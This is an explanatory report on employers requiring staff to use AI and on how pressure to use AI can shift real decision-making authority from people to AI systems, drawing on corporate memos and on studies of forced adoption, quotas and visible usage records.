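# Requiring staff to use AI, and limiting how far it replaces human decisions

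## What an AI mandate is, and what it means to hand over a decision

An AI mandate is a commitment by an organisation's leaders that its staff will use artificial intelligence in their work. Many employers used to offer AI tools and let staff decide whether to use them, but since 2025 a good number have required their use. In a September 2025 survey of 1,295 companies by AI Resume Builder, 58% required at least some employees to use AI, according to IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026). Softer pressure is spreading too. In October 2025, about 42% of tech workers said their direct manager expected them to use AI day to day, up from 32% eight months earlier, according to a survey in Hindustan Times' *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It*. Both surveys come from firms with a commercial interest in AI or hiring, so the figures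 are a rough guide.

An AI mandate concerns how people work. Who makes decisions, such as whether to pay an insurance claim or release a software change, is a separate matter. An employer can require heavy use of AI while officially leaving every decision with the people who made it before.

### From expectation to dismissal

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company, uses "mandate" for everything from a stated expectation to enforced adoption. It puts Shopify, the e-commerce company, at the mild end, for making effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. Microsoft went further in mid-2025. Julia Liuson, who headed the division behind its coding tools, told staff that using AI was "no longer optional" and urged managers to consider it when judging performance, according to ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles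 were bad*. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a company with a stricter rule. From the end of March 2025, about 5,000 employees outside production each had to send an AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. A first failure brought a formal warning, and repeated failure a fine of RMB 200 (a little under $30). At the far end, Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

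That scale ranks mandates by what happens to someone who does not comply. Employers also differ in what they count. The 200 queries are a usage quota, a minimum amount of AI use per person. Other employers might count hours or tokens. A token is the unit of text that an AI model processes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Vendors often bill by the token, so the invoice is also a record of use.

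An output target requires more finished work and treats AI as the means. The company that He and colleagues studied set one in June 2025, when its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a developer's proposed change to a software codebase. If the change passes review, someone merges it into the shared code.

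AI use can grow much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, that company's token spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. A manager who looked only at token spending would have badly overestimated the change in output, and even a count of pull requests doesn't measure whether the new code was worth having.

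### Tasks and decisions

Writing the change in a pull request is a task, a piece of work that produces something. Merging the change is a decision. In a paper on how organisations make strategic choices, Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théorêt (1976) defined a decision as "a specific commitment to action", usually a commitment of resources.

The same distinction applies in an insurance office. Drafting a letter that refuses a claim is a task, because an officer can ask an AI system for three versions and throw them all away without leaving the claimant worse off. Refusing the claim is a decision, because the insurer commits itself not to pay and the claimant must accept that or appeal.

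Delegation here means letting an AI system settle a matter that a person used to settle. Most of what staff do with a chatbot falls outside that definition, but the boundary is not sharp. Suppose the system condenses a sixty-page claim file to one page and leaves out the doctor's letter that would have changed the officer's mind. The system was only asked to summarise, but its summary has largely settled the claim. In *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper on AI advice to managers, Park (2026) lists such compression among the reasons AI attracts them and notes that it shapes what reaches the person who decides.

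### Five degrees of delegation

For any one decision, the arrangement between a person and an AI system usually falls into one of five degrees. With an insurance claim they look like this:

1. AI informs. The system gathers the policy, the medical records and past claims, and the officer decides.
2. AI recommends. The system adds "pay" or "refuse", with reasons, and the officer decides.
3. AI acts after approval. The system has the refusal ready and sends it once the officer clicks.
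4. AI acts unless vetoed. The system will send the refusal at five o'clock unless the officer stops it.
5. AI acts alone. The system sends the refusal, and the officer learns of it afterwards or not at all.

An officer can stop the system from refusing a claim whether the system needs the officer's approval or the officer only has a veto. But if the officer is ill or busy with something else, the claim waits when approval is required, whereas the refusal goes out when the system needs only the absence of a veto.

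Scales like this one come from engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of control for remotely operated underwater vehicles, from a human who gets no help to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, extended this single scale to four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and much less so in another. An insurer's software might collect and summarise every document unsupervised but only recommend a decision. The five degrees above mostly track how actions are selected and carried out, so they would miss the loss of the doctor's letter, which happened earlier, during the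 analysis.

Cutting ten levels to five has precedent. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its five levels to ranges on the older scale. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out a different five levels for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out work in several steps. They name each level after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, has since adopted these roles. Most usefully for an employer, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a simple job.

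### Formal and real authority

A degree of delegation describes an arrangement on paper, and practice can come to differ from it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Its examples involve only people. Shareholders have limited control over their board, the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that the divisions send up.

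In their model, a boss and a subordinate are looking for a project. Either may learn how the candidate projects would turn out, but learning takes effort. A boss who learns this picks the best project and can ignore the subordinate's advice. For a boss who doesn't, a blind choice could turn out much worse than accepting whatever an informed subordinate proposes. The boss therefore does best to accept the proposal, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

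Let E be the chance that the boss is informed and e the chance that the subordinate is. Let B be the value to the boss of the boss's own favourite project, and α the fraction of that value which the subordinate's favourite brings on average. Before subtracting the cost of the boss's effort, the boss can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The first term covers the cases that the boss controls, and the second covers those in which the boss approves what subordinates propose. E can shrink even when nobody is lazy. A boss with more subordinates has less attention for each, and a short deadline leaves time only for a quick look. Trust also reduces E, because the boss approves without checking if α is high enough.

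Suppose a claims officer must sign 100 decisions a day but has time to read only ten files. An AI system recommends an outcome for every claim, and no decision goes out without the officer's signature, so the formal arrangement is "AI acts after approval". The officer decides the ten claims they read, but the other ninety people get the recommended outcome even if the officer would have disagreed with it, so for them the arrangement is hardly different from "AI acts alone".

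The formula shows why an insurer might be content with this arrangement. E is 0.1, and e is 1 because the system always has a recommendation. Suppose that α is 0.95 and that the right decision on a claim is worth 100 to the insurer. The average claim is then worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 95 = 95.5, against 100 if the officer read everything. The insurer loses 4.5% of the value, but the officer does nine-tenths less reading. That may well be worthwhile for the insurer, though the calculation leaves out what claimants lose when their claims are wrongly refused. The arrangement can last for years without anyone feeling that they handed something over.

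The officer has lost most of the real authority. How much remains depends largely on who picks the ten files. An officer who chooses the largest and oddest claims may still control much of what matters, but if the AI system chooses, even what the officer reads depends on it. The officer can also use the signature as leverage. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that an uninformed boss can sometimes withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence ruling out the worst option. A claims officer could likewise decline to sign any refusal that arrives without the policy clause and the document behind it. That demand alone would not meet the stricter standard in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which counts approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks and genuinely override. By that standard, ninety of the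 day's hundred signatures are probably not substantive approvals.

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from a theory about bosses and subordinates. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied it to AI, and Park later applied it to the commercial models that companies now buy. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers keep the formal sign-off. The part of the theory about information carries over easily to software, because an officer who has not read the file is uninformed whether a person or an AI wrote the recommendation.

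The part about incentives fits less well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, overloading the boss has an upside, because subordinates who expect little interference put more effort into finding good projects. They conclude that the best size of firm always leaves the boss somewhat overloaded. An AI claims system presumably does not work any harder when the officer stops reading. With AI, then, the loss of control remains but most of that benefit disappears, so the arrangement has to be justified by the time it saves.

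Some of the authority may also end up outside the organisation. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The tuned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the business context justified a change. An insurer using a vendor's closed model can rewrite its prompts but cannot undo that training.

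### Whether pressure to use AI can move authority

This is where mandates and decisions meet. Can pressure to use AI move real authority even when no rule about decisions has changed?

Theory gives some reason to expect that requiring staff to use AI will reduce human checking. Suppose the insurer tells its claims staff to handle twice as many files with the help of AI, but still requires an officer to sign each decision. An officer who used to read one file in ten now reads one in twenty, so E, the share of files read, falls from 0.1 to 0.05. A usage quota might instead reduce checking through habit. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), on what workers need from workplace AI, describes settings in which AI output had become the default, so workers normally followed it and found it burdensome to deviate. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would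 add to the effect.

Something like this may have happened at the software company with the doubling target, where the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. But new models and tools arrived during the same period, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from the target's.

He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI use on output with a staggered comparison, which sets people already under a change against people not yet under it, in the same months. For example, suppose one developer starts using AI in March and a colleague has not started by April. Between February and April, the first goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, and the second from 10 to 12. The colleague gained 2 without AI, perhaps because April was busy for everyone, so the estimated effect of AI is the first developer's gain of 6 minus 2, or 4. Comparing only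 their April totals would give an estimate of 14, but 10 of that gap already existed in February. This matters because early adopters at the company were already far more productive than their colleagues before they used the tools.

The subtraction is valid only if the first developer would also have gained 2 without AI, which is called the parallel trends assumption. It fails if that developer was already speeding up, which would be visible in data from earlier months. It also fails if the developer began working longer hours in the same month they started using AI, which would not be visible in the earlier data.

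Researchers can estimate the effect of using AI because developers took it up at different times, but He and colleagues do not estimate a separate effect for the mandate because it reached everyone on the same date. The company with the 200-query quota offers a better chance to study the effect of pressure. Headquarters cut the quota to 100 in July 2025, but branches passed on the news at different times and 15 of them kept enforcing the old quota, so for a while some employees had to meet twice the quota of others who used the same AI interface.

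## Why employers push AI use from the top

The best-known AI mandates began with a chief executive or division head writing or speaking to staff, and dashboards and review forms came later. Some of these leaders published their policies or described them in interviews. Others wrote only for their own employees, so outsiders depend on leaked emails and unnamed staff to learn about those policies.

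### The policies from 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the business-software company IgniteTech, concluded that generative AI was an "existential" matter. He set aside every Monday for AI projects, in sales and marketing as well as engineering, and banned customer calls and budget work on those days. The company spent 20% of its payroll on training. It parted with staff who flatly refused, and by early 2024 it had replaced nearly 80% of its workforce. *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Fortune magazine reviewed the headcount figures behind that share, but the explanation for the turnover comes from Vaughan.

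Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, sent staff a memo in late March 2025 (Nolan, 2025) and soon published it himself because someone was already leaking it. In it, he made AI use a "fundamental expectation" and added questions about it to performance and peer reviews. He also required teams that want more people or resources to first show why they cannot get the work done with AI.

On April 28, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, shared a similar memo on LinkedIn. In the text that Willison (2025) reproduced, von Ahn wrote that teams would get headcount only if they could not automate more of their work. Duolingo would also evaluate AI use in performance reviews and gradually stop paying contractors for work that AI could handle.

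Microsoft's "no longer optional" message became public in June 2025, when Business Insider saw Julia Liuson's email to managers. Davis (2025) reported in *‘No Longer Optional’* that the company was still only considering formal measures of AI use. By February 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Microsoft managers were asking about AI in performance discussions and expected staff to quantify their use.

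Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a staff meeting in July 2025 that employees had to use AI daily for the company to move forward, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. In 2026 AI use began to count in some software engineers' reviews. A spokeswoman confirmed only that managers may consider it but don't have to. Four employees told Business Insider that the change also applied to sales and strategy staff, according to People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI*.

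The dismissals at Coinbase are public because its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described them on a podcast. Armstrong had bought licences for two AI coding assistants and heard that getting every engineer started might take several quarters. He gave them until the end of the week and called a Saturday meeting for anyone who missed the deadline. Armstrong said a few had just returned from a trip, but others had no good reason, "and they got fired" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*). Engineers only had to set up the tools and did not yet have to use them every day.

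In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture began collecting data on some senior staff's weekly log-ins to its AI tools, and an internal email told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), which carries the Financial Times' report on the email, adds that the policy exempts staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts. Accenture did not dispute the email in its reply, and said that serving clients well "requires the adoption of the latest tools and technologies".

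Meta's position is the least clear. In November 2025 its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff in a memo that the company would reward "exceptional AI-driven impact" and assess it in reviews from 2026, according to HR Grapevine (2025). When reporters described this as grading people on AI use, a spokesperson told IT Brew that Meta looked at the tools' impact, not their usage. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, citing WIRED, that in September 2026 Meta removed "usage of AI" as a criterion from its review guidance, which now states that results "can be supported by AI or other means". Meta called this a clarification and said it had always rated contributions. That is hard to reconcile with the deletion, unless managers had given the usage criterion no weight. Some employees say they experienced it as a real change.

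### Outside American technology firms

Shoosmiths, a British law firm, offered its staff a shared bonus of £1 million if they sent a million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the year to March 2026, or roughly 830 prompts for each of its 1,200 or so staff. Staff reached the target four months early. "We just wanted people to use the technology," chief executive David Jackson said, according to The Irish Times. But Shoosmiths also restricted Copilot to what it called the business of law, such as research and emails, and reserved "the practice of law" for its lawyers.

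Some Chinese technology leaders have been blunter in public. Luo Fuli, who leads work on large AI models at the phone maker Xiaomi, said that team members who had fewer than 100 AI conversations a day could resign. In April 2026 the founder of DingTalk, a workplace messaging service, said in a speech that its staff were no longer allowed to write documents by hand or take notes in meetings. Both statements appear in Huxiu's *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026), an article on Chinese employers that force staff to use AI. Other cases in the article have weaker support. It relies on press reports for AI targets at Alibaba's e-commerce business and the delivery company Meituan, and on a pseudonymous programmer for the claim that a Shenzhen firm wants AI to generate more than 80% of each programmer's code.

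### Where the pressure comes from

Fear of rivals is the best-documented cause, because leaders state it themselves. Lütke compared Shopify to the Red Queen's race in the *Alice* books, in which runners must keep running to stay where they are. He wrote that in a company growing 20–40% a year, everyone has to improve at least that fast just to requalify for their job. Vaughan said of IgniteTech, "We're just not getting run over from behind yet." Huxiu concludes that managers' fear of missing out explains more of the Chinese mandates than any plan to save labour. It describes staff who invent AI results to fill in daily reports, and others who pass off their own plans as AI's to get them approved. Such fear can spread between companies without anyone measuring a gain, because competitors see each new mandate as evidence that they are behind.

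Leaders also require staff to use AI when encouragement hasn't worked. Lütke had spent the previous summer encouraging staff to tinker with AI and decided that this had been "too much of a suggestion". eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports second-hand that internal surveys at Meta found many engineers did not use the available tools consistently. Three executives at the Big Four accounting and consulting firms told the Financial Times that senior managers and partners were harder to persuade than junior staff.

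Low recorded use may mean that employees are hiding their use of AI, however. Andrew Anagnost, who runs the software maker Autodesk, found that the biggest obstacle was access. Autodesk had blocked some coding tools, and its employees were using them in secret. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many office workers also hid their use because they worried that it would look like cheating. An employer in that position would need to unblock the tools or reassure people rather than mandate AI use.

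Flat-fee licences give employers another reason to push AI use. A company that pays $30 a month for each of 1,000 employees owes $360,000 a year whether or not anyone logs in, and extra queries cost it nothing, so pushing staff to use the tool looks sensible. Joshua Brown, security chief at Spektrum Labs, told IT Brew that leaders want at least to know that they are getting their money's worth. When the vendor bills by the token, employers have a reason to discourage pointless queries, because each one adds to the bill. As vendors moved to token billing in 2026, some employers began to cap use. Amazon took down its internal leaderboards of AI use, and a senior vice-president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

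The evidence that boards and investors are behind the mandates is mostly circumstantial. In the opinion of ITPro's news editor, high usage gives executives figures to show a board that has paid for the tools. Two facts make this plausible. A recent survey by the Wharton School and GBK Collective, a research consultancy, found that only 35% of companies across all industries reported a positive return on generative AI. Accenture tied promotion to AI after its share price had fallen 42% in a year. Neither fact shows that a board asked for a mandate. Investors who want a return might equally ask for less AI use, if much of it is waste.

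Companies that sell AI have another reason to push its use, which is to persuade customers. Brian Elliott, who advises companies on the future of work, told Hindustan Times that customers will be harder to convince if Microsoft, Amazon or Google can't make its own tools work internally. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, now requires employees to request paid leave through one. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose sales depend on AI use, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. AI developers, which also delegate some of their own research to models, have the same interest in showing their products in use. But advertising explains only part of the pattern, since Liuson's email at Microsoft counted competitors' tools as well as the company's own, and Coinbase bought its coding assistants from other companies.

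### What middle managers do with the pressure

A chief executive can announce an AI mandate, but supervisors decide how hard to press it on their teams. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the executive has the formal authority to adopt AI, but much of the real authority may lie with people lower in the organization. In an earlier case, workers in Pakistani football factories resisted a cost-saving technology by misinforming the owners about it.

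In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on how managers respond to news about AI. In November 2025 they used Prolific, an online research panel, to recruit about 1,000 managers in the United States and as many in the United Kingdom, all of whom supervised at least one employee. They registered the outcomes they would measure and their main analyses beforehand, which limits the scope for picking out striking results afterwards.

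The managers first answered questions about their teams. Each then watched one of three randomly assigned videos, which were about two minutes long. The control group, 40% of the managers, saw neutral facts about AI companies. Another 30% saw a summary of research on AI's productivity benefits, and the remaining 30% saw evidence that AI displaces workers. Afterwards, all the managers reported how likely they were to expand or cut their team's use of AI, whether they would argue for more of it in the organisation, and how they expected their headcount to change.

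The video on productivity had no detectable average effect. Most of these managers had little left to learn from it, since nearly three-quarters said their teams already used AI at least a few times a week. The video did make managers somewhat more willing to argue for AI if their teams seldom used it.

The video on displacement had a large effect, lowering managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average) and their willingness to argue for it by 0.44. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with the one in two expected if it had no effect. Their hiring plans also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations. The managers wanted less AI and fewer new hires, whereas they should have wanted more AI and fewer people if they thought of AI chiefly as a replacement for staff.

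Merritt and colleagues then checked which beliefs had changed. Managers who saw the displacement video rated AI's benefits lower and its risks higher. Together, these two changes account for about 70% of the fall in adoption plans but little of the fall in hiring plans. The researchers speculate that a general sense of uncertainty may have contributed to the fall in hiring plans.

Many mandates contain the same message as that video. A rule that approves new staff only when AI cannot do the job presents AI to every manager as an alternative to people. Amazon's chief executive has warned that AI could mean a smaller workforce. Coinbase laid off 14% of its staff in May 2026, and Armstrong argued that management "layers slow things down", according to Fortune (2026). If the experiment is a guide, executives who talk this way while demanding more AI use are weakening support among the people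 who have to carry out the demand. This may be one reason some executives track log-ins centrally instead of relying on supervisors, though the experiment did not test that.

The study is an imperfect guide to what managers do at work. The researchers recorded managers' intentions minutes after a video and didn't check what they later did. People on an online panel are also likely to be more comfortable with digital tools than most managers. Most importantly, watching a video doesn't affect a manager's career. A manager whose bonus depends on the team's AI use could find the evidence on displacement alarming and still enforce the mandate.

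### Whether employers should compel

The best argument for requiring staff to use AI is that, left to themselves, they may learn less than would be good for them and for the firm. Lütke wrote that using AI well is a skill people acquire by "using it a lot", and he sensed that many give up when their first prompt produces something poor. If learning a tool takes an employee 20 hours and then saves one hour a week, the employee recovers the time within five months, but a deadline on Friday is a good reason to put it off this week, and again the next. Colleagues would also benefit from shared prompts and shared mistakes, but the learner alone puts in the time. Joshua Wöhle, whose company Mindstone sells AI training, puts the case more harshly. Having trained thousands of people, he says that most "hate learning" and that forcing them through it is kinder than letting them fall behind.

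Vaughan says that IgniteTech finished 2024 with an operating margin near 75% (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) and can now build a product for customers in as little as four days. Nobody can tell how much of this came from requiring AI, because the company had also replaced most of its staff and made a major acquisition. The compulsory AI Mondays and the training budget did not win over the existing staff. Vaughan would do it all again, but he does not recommend that other companies replace 80% of their staff.

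The strongest reply is that people do need practice, but that this doesn't justify rewarding use permanently. An engineer who has learned the tool still has to judge whether it suits each task, and knows more about the task than the chief executive does. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* advises employers to ask for judicious use rather than the "reflexive" use Lütke asked for. Rewarding use also deprives the employer of information. When staff choose freely, low use in one kind of work suggests that the tool is weak there or that nobody has shown them how to use it. Once their reviews depend on use, they have a reason to use it everywhere, and the employer loses that information. IBM tries to preserve it by monitoring use without a formal incentive, and may ask a team why it isn't using a tool that should save time.

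Defenders of mandates can answer that the tools keep changing, so someone who gave up on one a year ago may now be wrong about it. That is a good reason to make people try again from time to time, but a much weaker reason to count their use every month.

Duolingo's employees had asked whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake, and after about a year von Ahn came round to their view. In April 2026 he said that the company had dropped AI use from performance reviews, as Munis (2026) reported in *‘I’m not going to force you’*. He explained that employees should do the job "as well as possible", according to Entrepreneur's *Duolingo’s CEO Sparked Backlash Over Performance Reviews*. AI would often help with that, but nobody would have to use it where it didn't. Meta made a similar retreat in September but did not give up on AI. Around the same time, its employees were trying out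 Hatch, an experimental agent that browses the web and operates other programs on a user's behalf, according to Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*.

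## Choosing what to require of staff

An employer that wants staff to use AI more can offer access with training, require a trial of fixed length, set a usage quota, set an output target, or rate AI use in performance reviews, which Duolingo and Meta have stopped doing. These options run roughly from least to most forceful, though a quota backed by fines may put more pressure on staff than a rating that managers fill in carelessly.

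### Access with training

An employer that only offers access to AI learns little beyond the number of licences, log-ins and people attending training. Those who take up the offer are mostly people who were already willing. *When Less Is More* reports that only 14.8% of employees at the company that later set the 200-query quota sent any queries in the first month of open access. In a field experiment at Alibaba, some customer-service agents who were given an AI tool didn't use it, so *Generative AI in Action* (2026) had to estimate the effect of using the tool separately from the effect of having it.

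Some staff who doubt an AI tool at first come to like it over time. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) followed staff at one organisation who had licences for Microsoft's Copilot. Scientific staff were lukewarm at first but later rated it much higher, especially for productivity, while administrators liked it from the start and their opinion changed little. These ratings are staff's own opinions, and the sample does not represent the whole organisation.

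The content of training may matter as much as whether staff get any. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Microsoft researchers ran with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Copilot. In the first task, pairs had to write a one-page plan. Half the pairs worked however they liked, and the other half had to meet online, talk the plan through and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. The pairs assigned this method were much less likely to produce a plan, and the plans they did produce were worse. Part of the problem was that 77 people assigned the method could not meet their partner online.

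In the second task, where employees worked alone, the best work from those whose training presented Copilot as a "thought partner", with practice in going back and forth, was better than the best work from those taught its buttons and prompt syntax. But one group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so the time of day could explain some of either result. The experiment is a reason, though not a strong one, to be wary of dictating how staff use AI.

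The weakness of making AI use voluntary is that sceptics can avoid the tool, or try it only on trivial work and learn nothing about how it handles more substantial tasks.

### A compulsory trial

The best evidence on forcing people to try a tool comes from *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, who worked with a large Chinese online education company. The company's salespeople booked trial lessons for prospective pupils aged 4 to 15. For each potential customer, a salesperson could pick a teacher from a list or click a button to have an algorithm pick one. The company had built the algorithm to maximise the share of trial lessons that led to a purchase, but the salespeople used it for only about one booking in five, and often for customers who seemed unlikely to buy.

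In May and June 2019, the company divided 171 salespeople into three groups for three weeks. One group of 59 could book only through the algorithm, because their screens no longer showed the list of teachers. Another 53 could book only by hand, and the remaining 59 could use either method. Before the experiment, the groups were similar in their use of the algorithm, their seniority and the quality of their leads.

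Over the following month, when everyone could choose again, staff who had been required to use the algorithm used it for 15.8 percentage points more of their bookings than they otherwise would have, judging by the group that had been free to choose throughout. They had started at about 21%, so their use rose by roughly three-quarters. They also used it more on good leads. Jiankun Sun, one of the researchers, writes in Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* that the effect did not fade during the study period.

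According to the researchers, salespeople had misjudged the algorithm because they had tried it on weak leads. Suppose that 20% of strong leads and 5% of weak ones buy, whether a salesperson or the algorithm picks the teacher. A salesperson who handles the strong leads and leaves the weak ones to the algorithm will see it convert 5%, compared with their own 20%. They may conclude that the algorithm is worse, although it is just as good, and keep giving it only weak leads. Three weeks of compulsory use ended this pattern because the algorithm got the strong leads too.

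The people whose conversion rates had risen most during the three weeks used the algorithm most afterwards. This counts against the explanation that people simply kept clicking the button out of habit. Cao told CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* that habit should have affected everyone in the group in much the same way. Cao and colleagues' appendices show that individual changes varied widely, with one person's use rising by 85 percentage points and another's falling by 42.

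According to those appendices, though, people's use of the algorithm before the experiment didn't respond to how well their recent bookings through it had converted. They therefore probably had a low opinion of it from the start, rather than one that fell week by week because of poor results. A few bookings on weak leads probably never gave them a reason to change it.

Conversion rates rose by about 1.6 percentage points during the experiment both for people who had to use the algorithm and for people who could choose, so the algorithm can't have caused most of the rise. Each person in the compulsory group also made only about 70 bookings in the three weeks, few enough for luck to move their conversion rate by a few points. Some of them may have credited the algorithm with good results it didn't cause. The compulsory group ended up with a fairer view of the algorithm, but an employer could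 give staff better evidence by publishing the results for the whole group.

Requiring staff to use the algorithm did not increase sales. The algorithm converted leads about as well as people did, and its benefit was that nobody had to spend time choosing a teacher. The requirement did not drive staff away either, since 11 of the 59 people who had to use the algorithm left during the experiment, compared with 12 of the 59 who could choose whether to use it.

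This finding may only partly apply to a chatbot in an office. The study covers one firm, a narrow prediction tool and one month of follow-up, and it predates ChatGPT by more than three years. Each booking produced a clear result within 17 days, whereas someone who drafts reports with AI may never find out whether it made them better. The salespeople also couldn't fake using the tool, because they no longer had a manual option. An employee required to use a chatbot can satisfy the rule by asking it a few pointless questions, then do the real work as before.

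The trial also delegated a decision to the algorithm, which chose the teacher for three weeks. That is tolerable when a bad choice leads to one disappointing trial lesson. An insurer that wants its claims officers to test an AI system fairly should have them consult it on every file, including the hard ones, but still decide the claims themselves.

Cao's study was meant to evaluate the algorithm rather than to study compulsion, and a fair evaluation needed some people to use it for all their leads and others for none. An employer has good reason to run a trial the same way, because it and its staff then find out at the same time whether the tool works. Cao warns that pressure without an explanation can increase resistance. The article's headline advice to "force employees to use AI" is broader than the evidence, which concerns three weeks of required use followed by a free choice.

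### Quotas and output targets

A usage quota measures activity. It is easy to run, applies equally to everyone and gets people started. At the company with the 200-query rule, first use rose sharply once the rule took effect. But a first query is only an experiment, and a quota lets staff choose which work to use the tool for. Someone can send 200 queries a month about trivial matters and never use the tool for important work, in which case the learning that Cao and colleagues found cannot happen. Quotas typically fail through gaming, where staff raise the measured number without doing more of what it was meant to measure.

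Some managers reward frequent AI use without setting a formal quota. The software company monday.com commissioned a survey of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore, which found that 87% had adjusted how they evaluate staff. Of these, 75% rewarded how often someone used AI and 63% gave more weight to critical thinking, according to The Business Times' *Performance appraisals*. Chris Jordan, who runs monday.com's Singapore business, said rewarding frequency leaves managers with more AI output to check.

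An output target measures finished work and lets staff decide when to use AI. This is its great advantage over a quota on AI use, because someone who works faster without AI can say so without being penalized. A target can also show whether AI use produces anything. It fails if it ignores quality, since the easiest way to produce more is often to check less. An employer that sets a target like the software company's doubling of pull requests therefore also needs to measure errors or rework, and should count the hours colleagues spend on review.

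### When managers can see who uses AI

An employer needs a record of each person's AI use to enforce a quota, and reviewers may also draw on it. Two experiments tested how people behave when they know someone will look at such a record.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After answering, each worker saw an AI model's answer, which was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. A human-resources specialist would then score the workers, and about 30% would get a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw only how many final answers were correct for one group, but for the others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI help.

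When workers' switching was visible, they switched on 26.2% of images instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but got no more of them right, and they were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Half of them also learned that the specialist already knew of their good record on Upwork, but this reassurance made no difference.

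Their worry was reasonable. Almog later had some of the workers score other workers' profiles, with a bonus that depended on choosing accurate ones. These scorers marked a profile down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer. Judging by their choices of public feedback, the workers mainly feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement.

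The effect occurs even when the observer has no influence on pay. In the smaller experiment, Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 people a bonus that depended only on a correct answer. Half of them expected a short video call at the end in which a researcher would go over their AI use. They switched answers 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. In an exploratory analysis, the effect appeared only among non-white participants. If that held in workplaces, visible records of AI use would harm some groups of staff more than others.

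Under an AI mandate, the incentive may point the other way, because visible use earns credit. Neither experiment tested that, but Almog's model covers it. Let κ be the chance that the AI's answer is right, and p the worker's confidence in their own. When only accuracy counts, the worker should switch whenever p is below κ. When the evaluator also sees the switching, the worker does best to switch when

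p < κ − λ

where λ is the penalty the worker expects for relying on AI a little more, expressed in units of accuracy. Suppose that κ is 0.85. With a penalty of 0.10, the worker switches only when less than 75% sure, so someone who is 80% sure keeps an answer that is less likely to be right than the AI's. A reward makes λ negative. If λ is −0.10, someone who is 90% sure gives up a good answer for one that is right 85% of the time. Each loses five points of accuracy on that image. The worker who is chasing the reward also hands real authority to the AI on a matter they understood better.

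Staff may face both pressures at once, with a dashboard that rewards AI use and colleagues who look down on it. A reward that exactly offset the penalty would bring people back to the best rule. But an employer can't observe λ, which surely differs between managers, so it would set the right reward only by luck.

Visibility also affects what people report. In a survey of 1,000 American workers by the workforce-analytics company Visier, 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders, according to ITPro's *Faking it*. Visier's head of research said this was more likely where employers had set mandates. Almog, by contrast, cites research in which people under-reported their AI use because it seemed undesirable. Self-reports can therefore overstate or understate AI use, depending on what people think the listener wants to hear.

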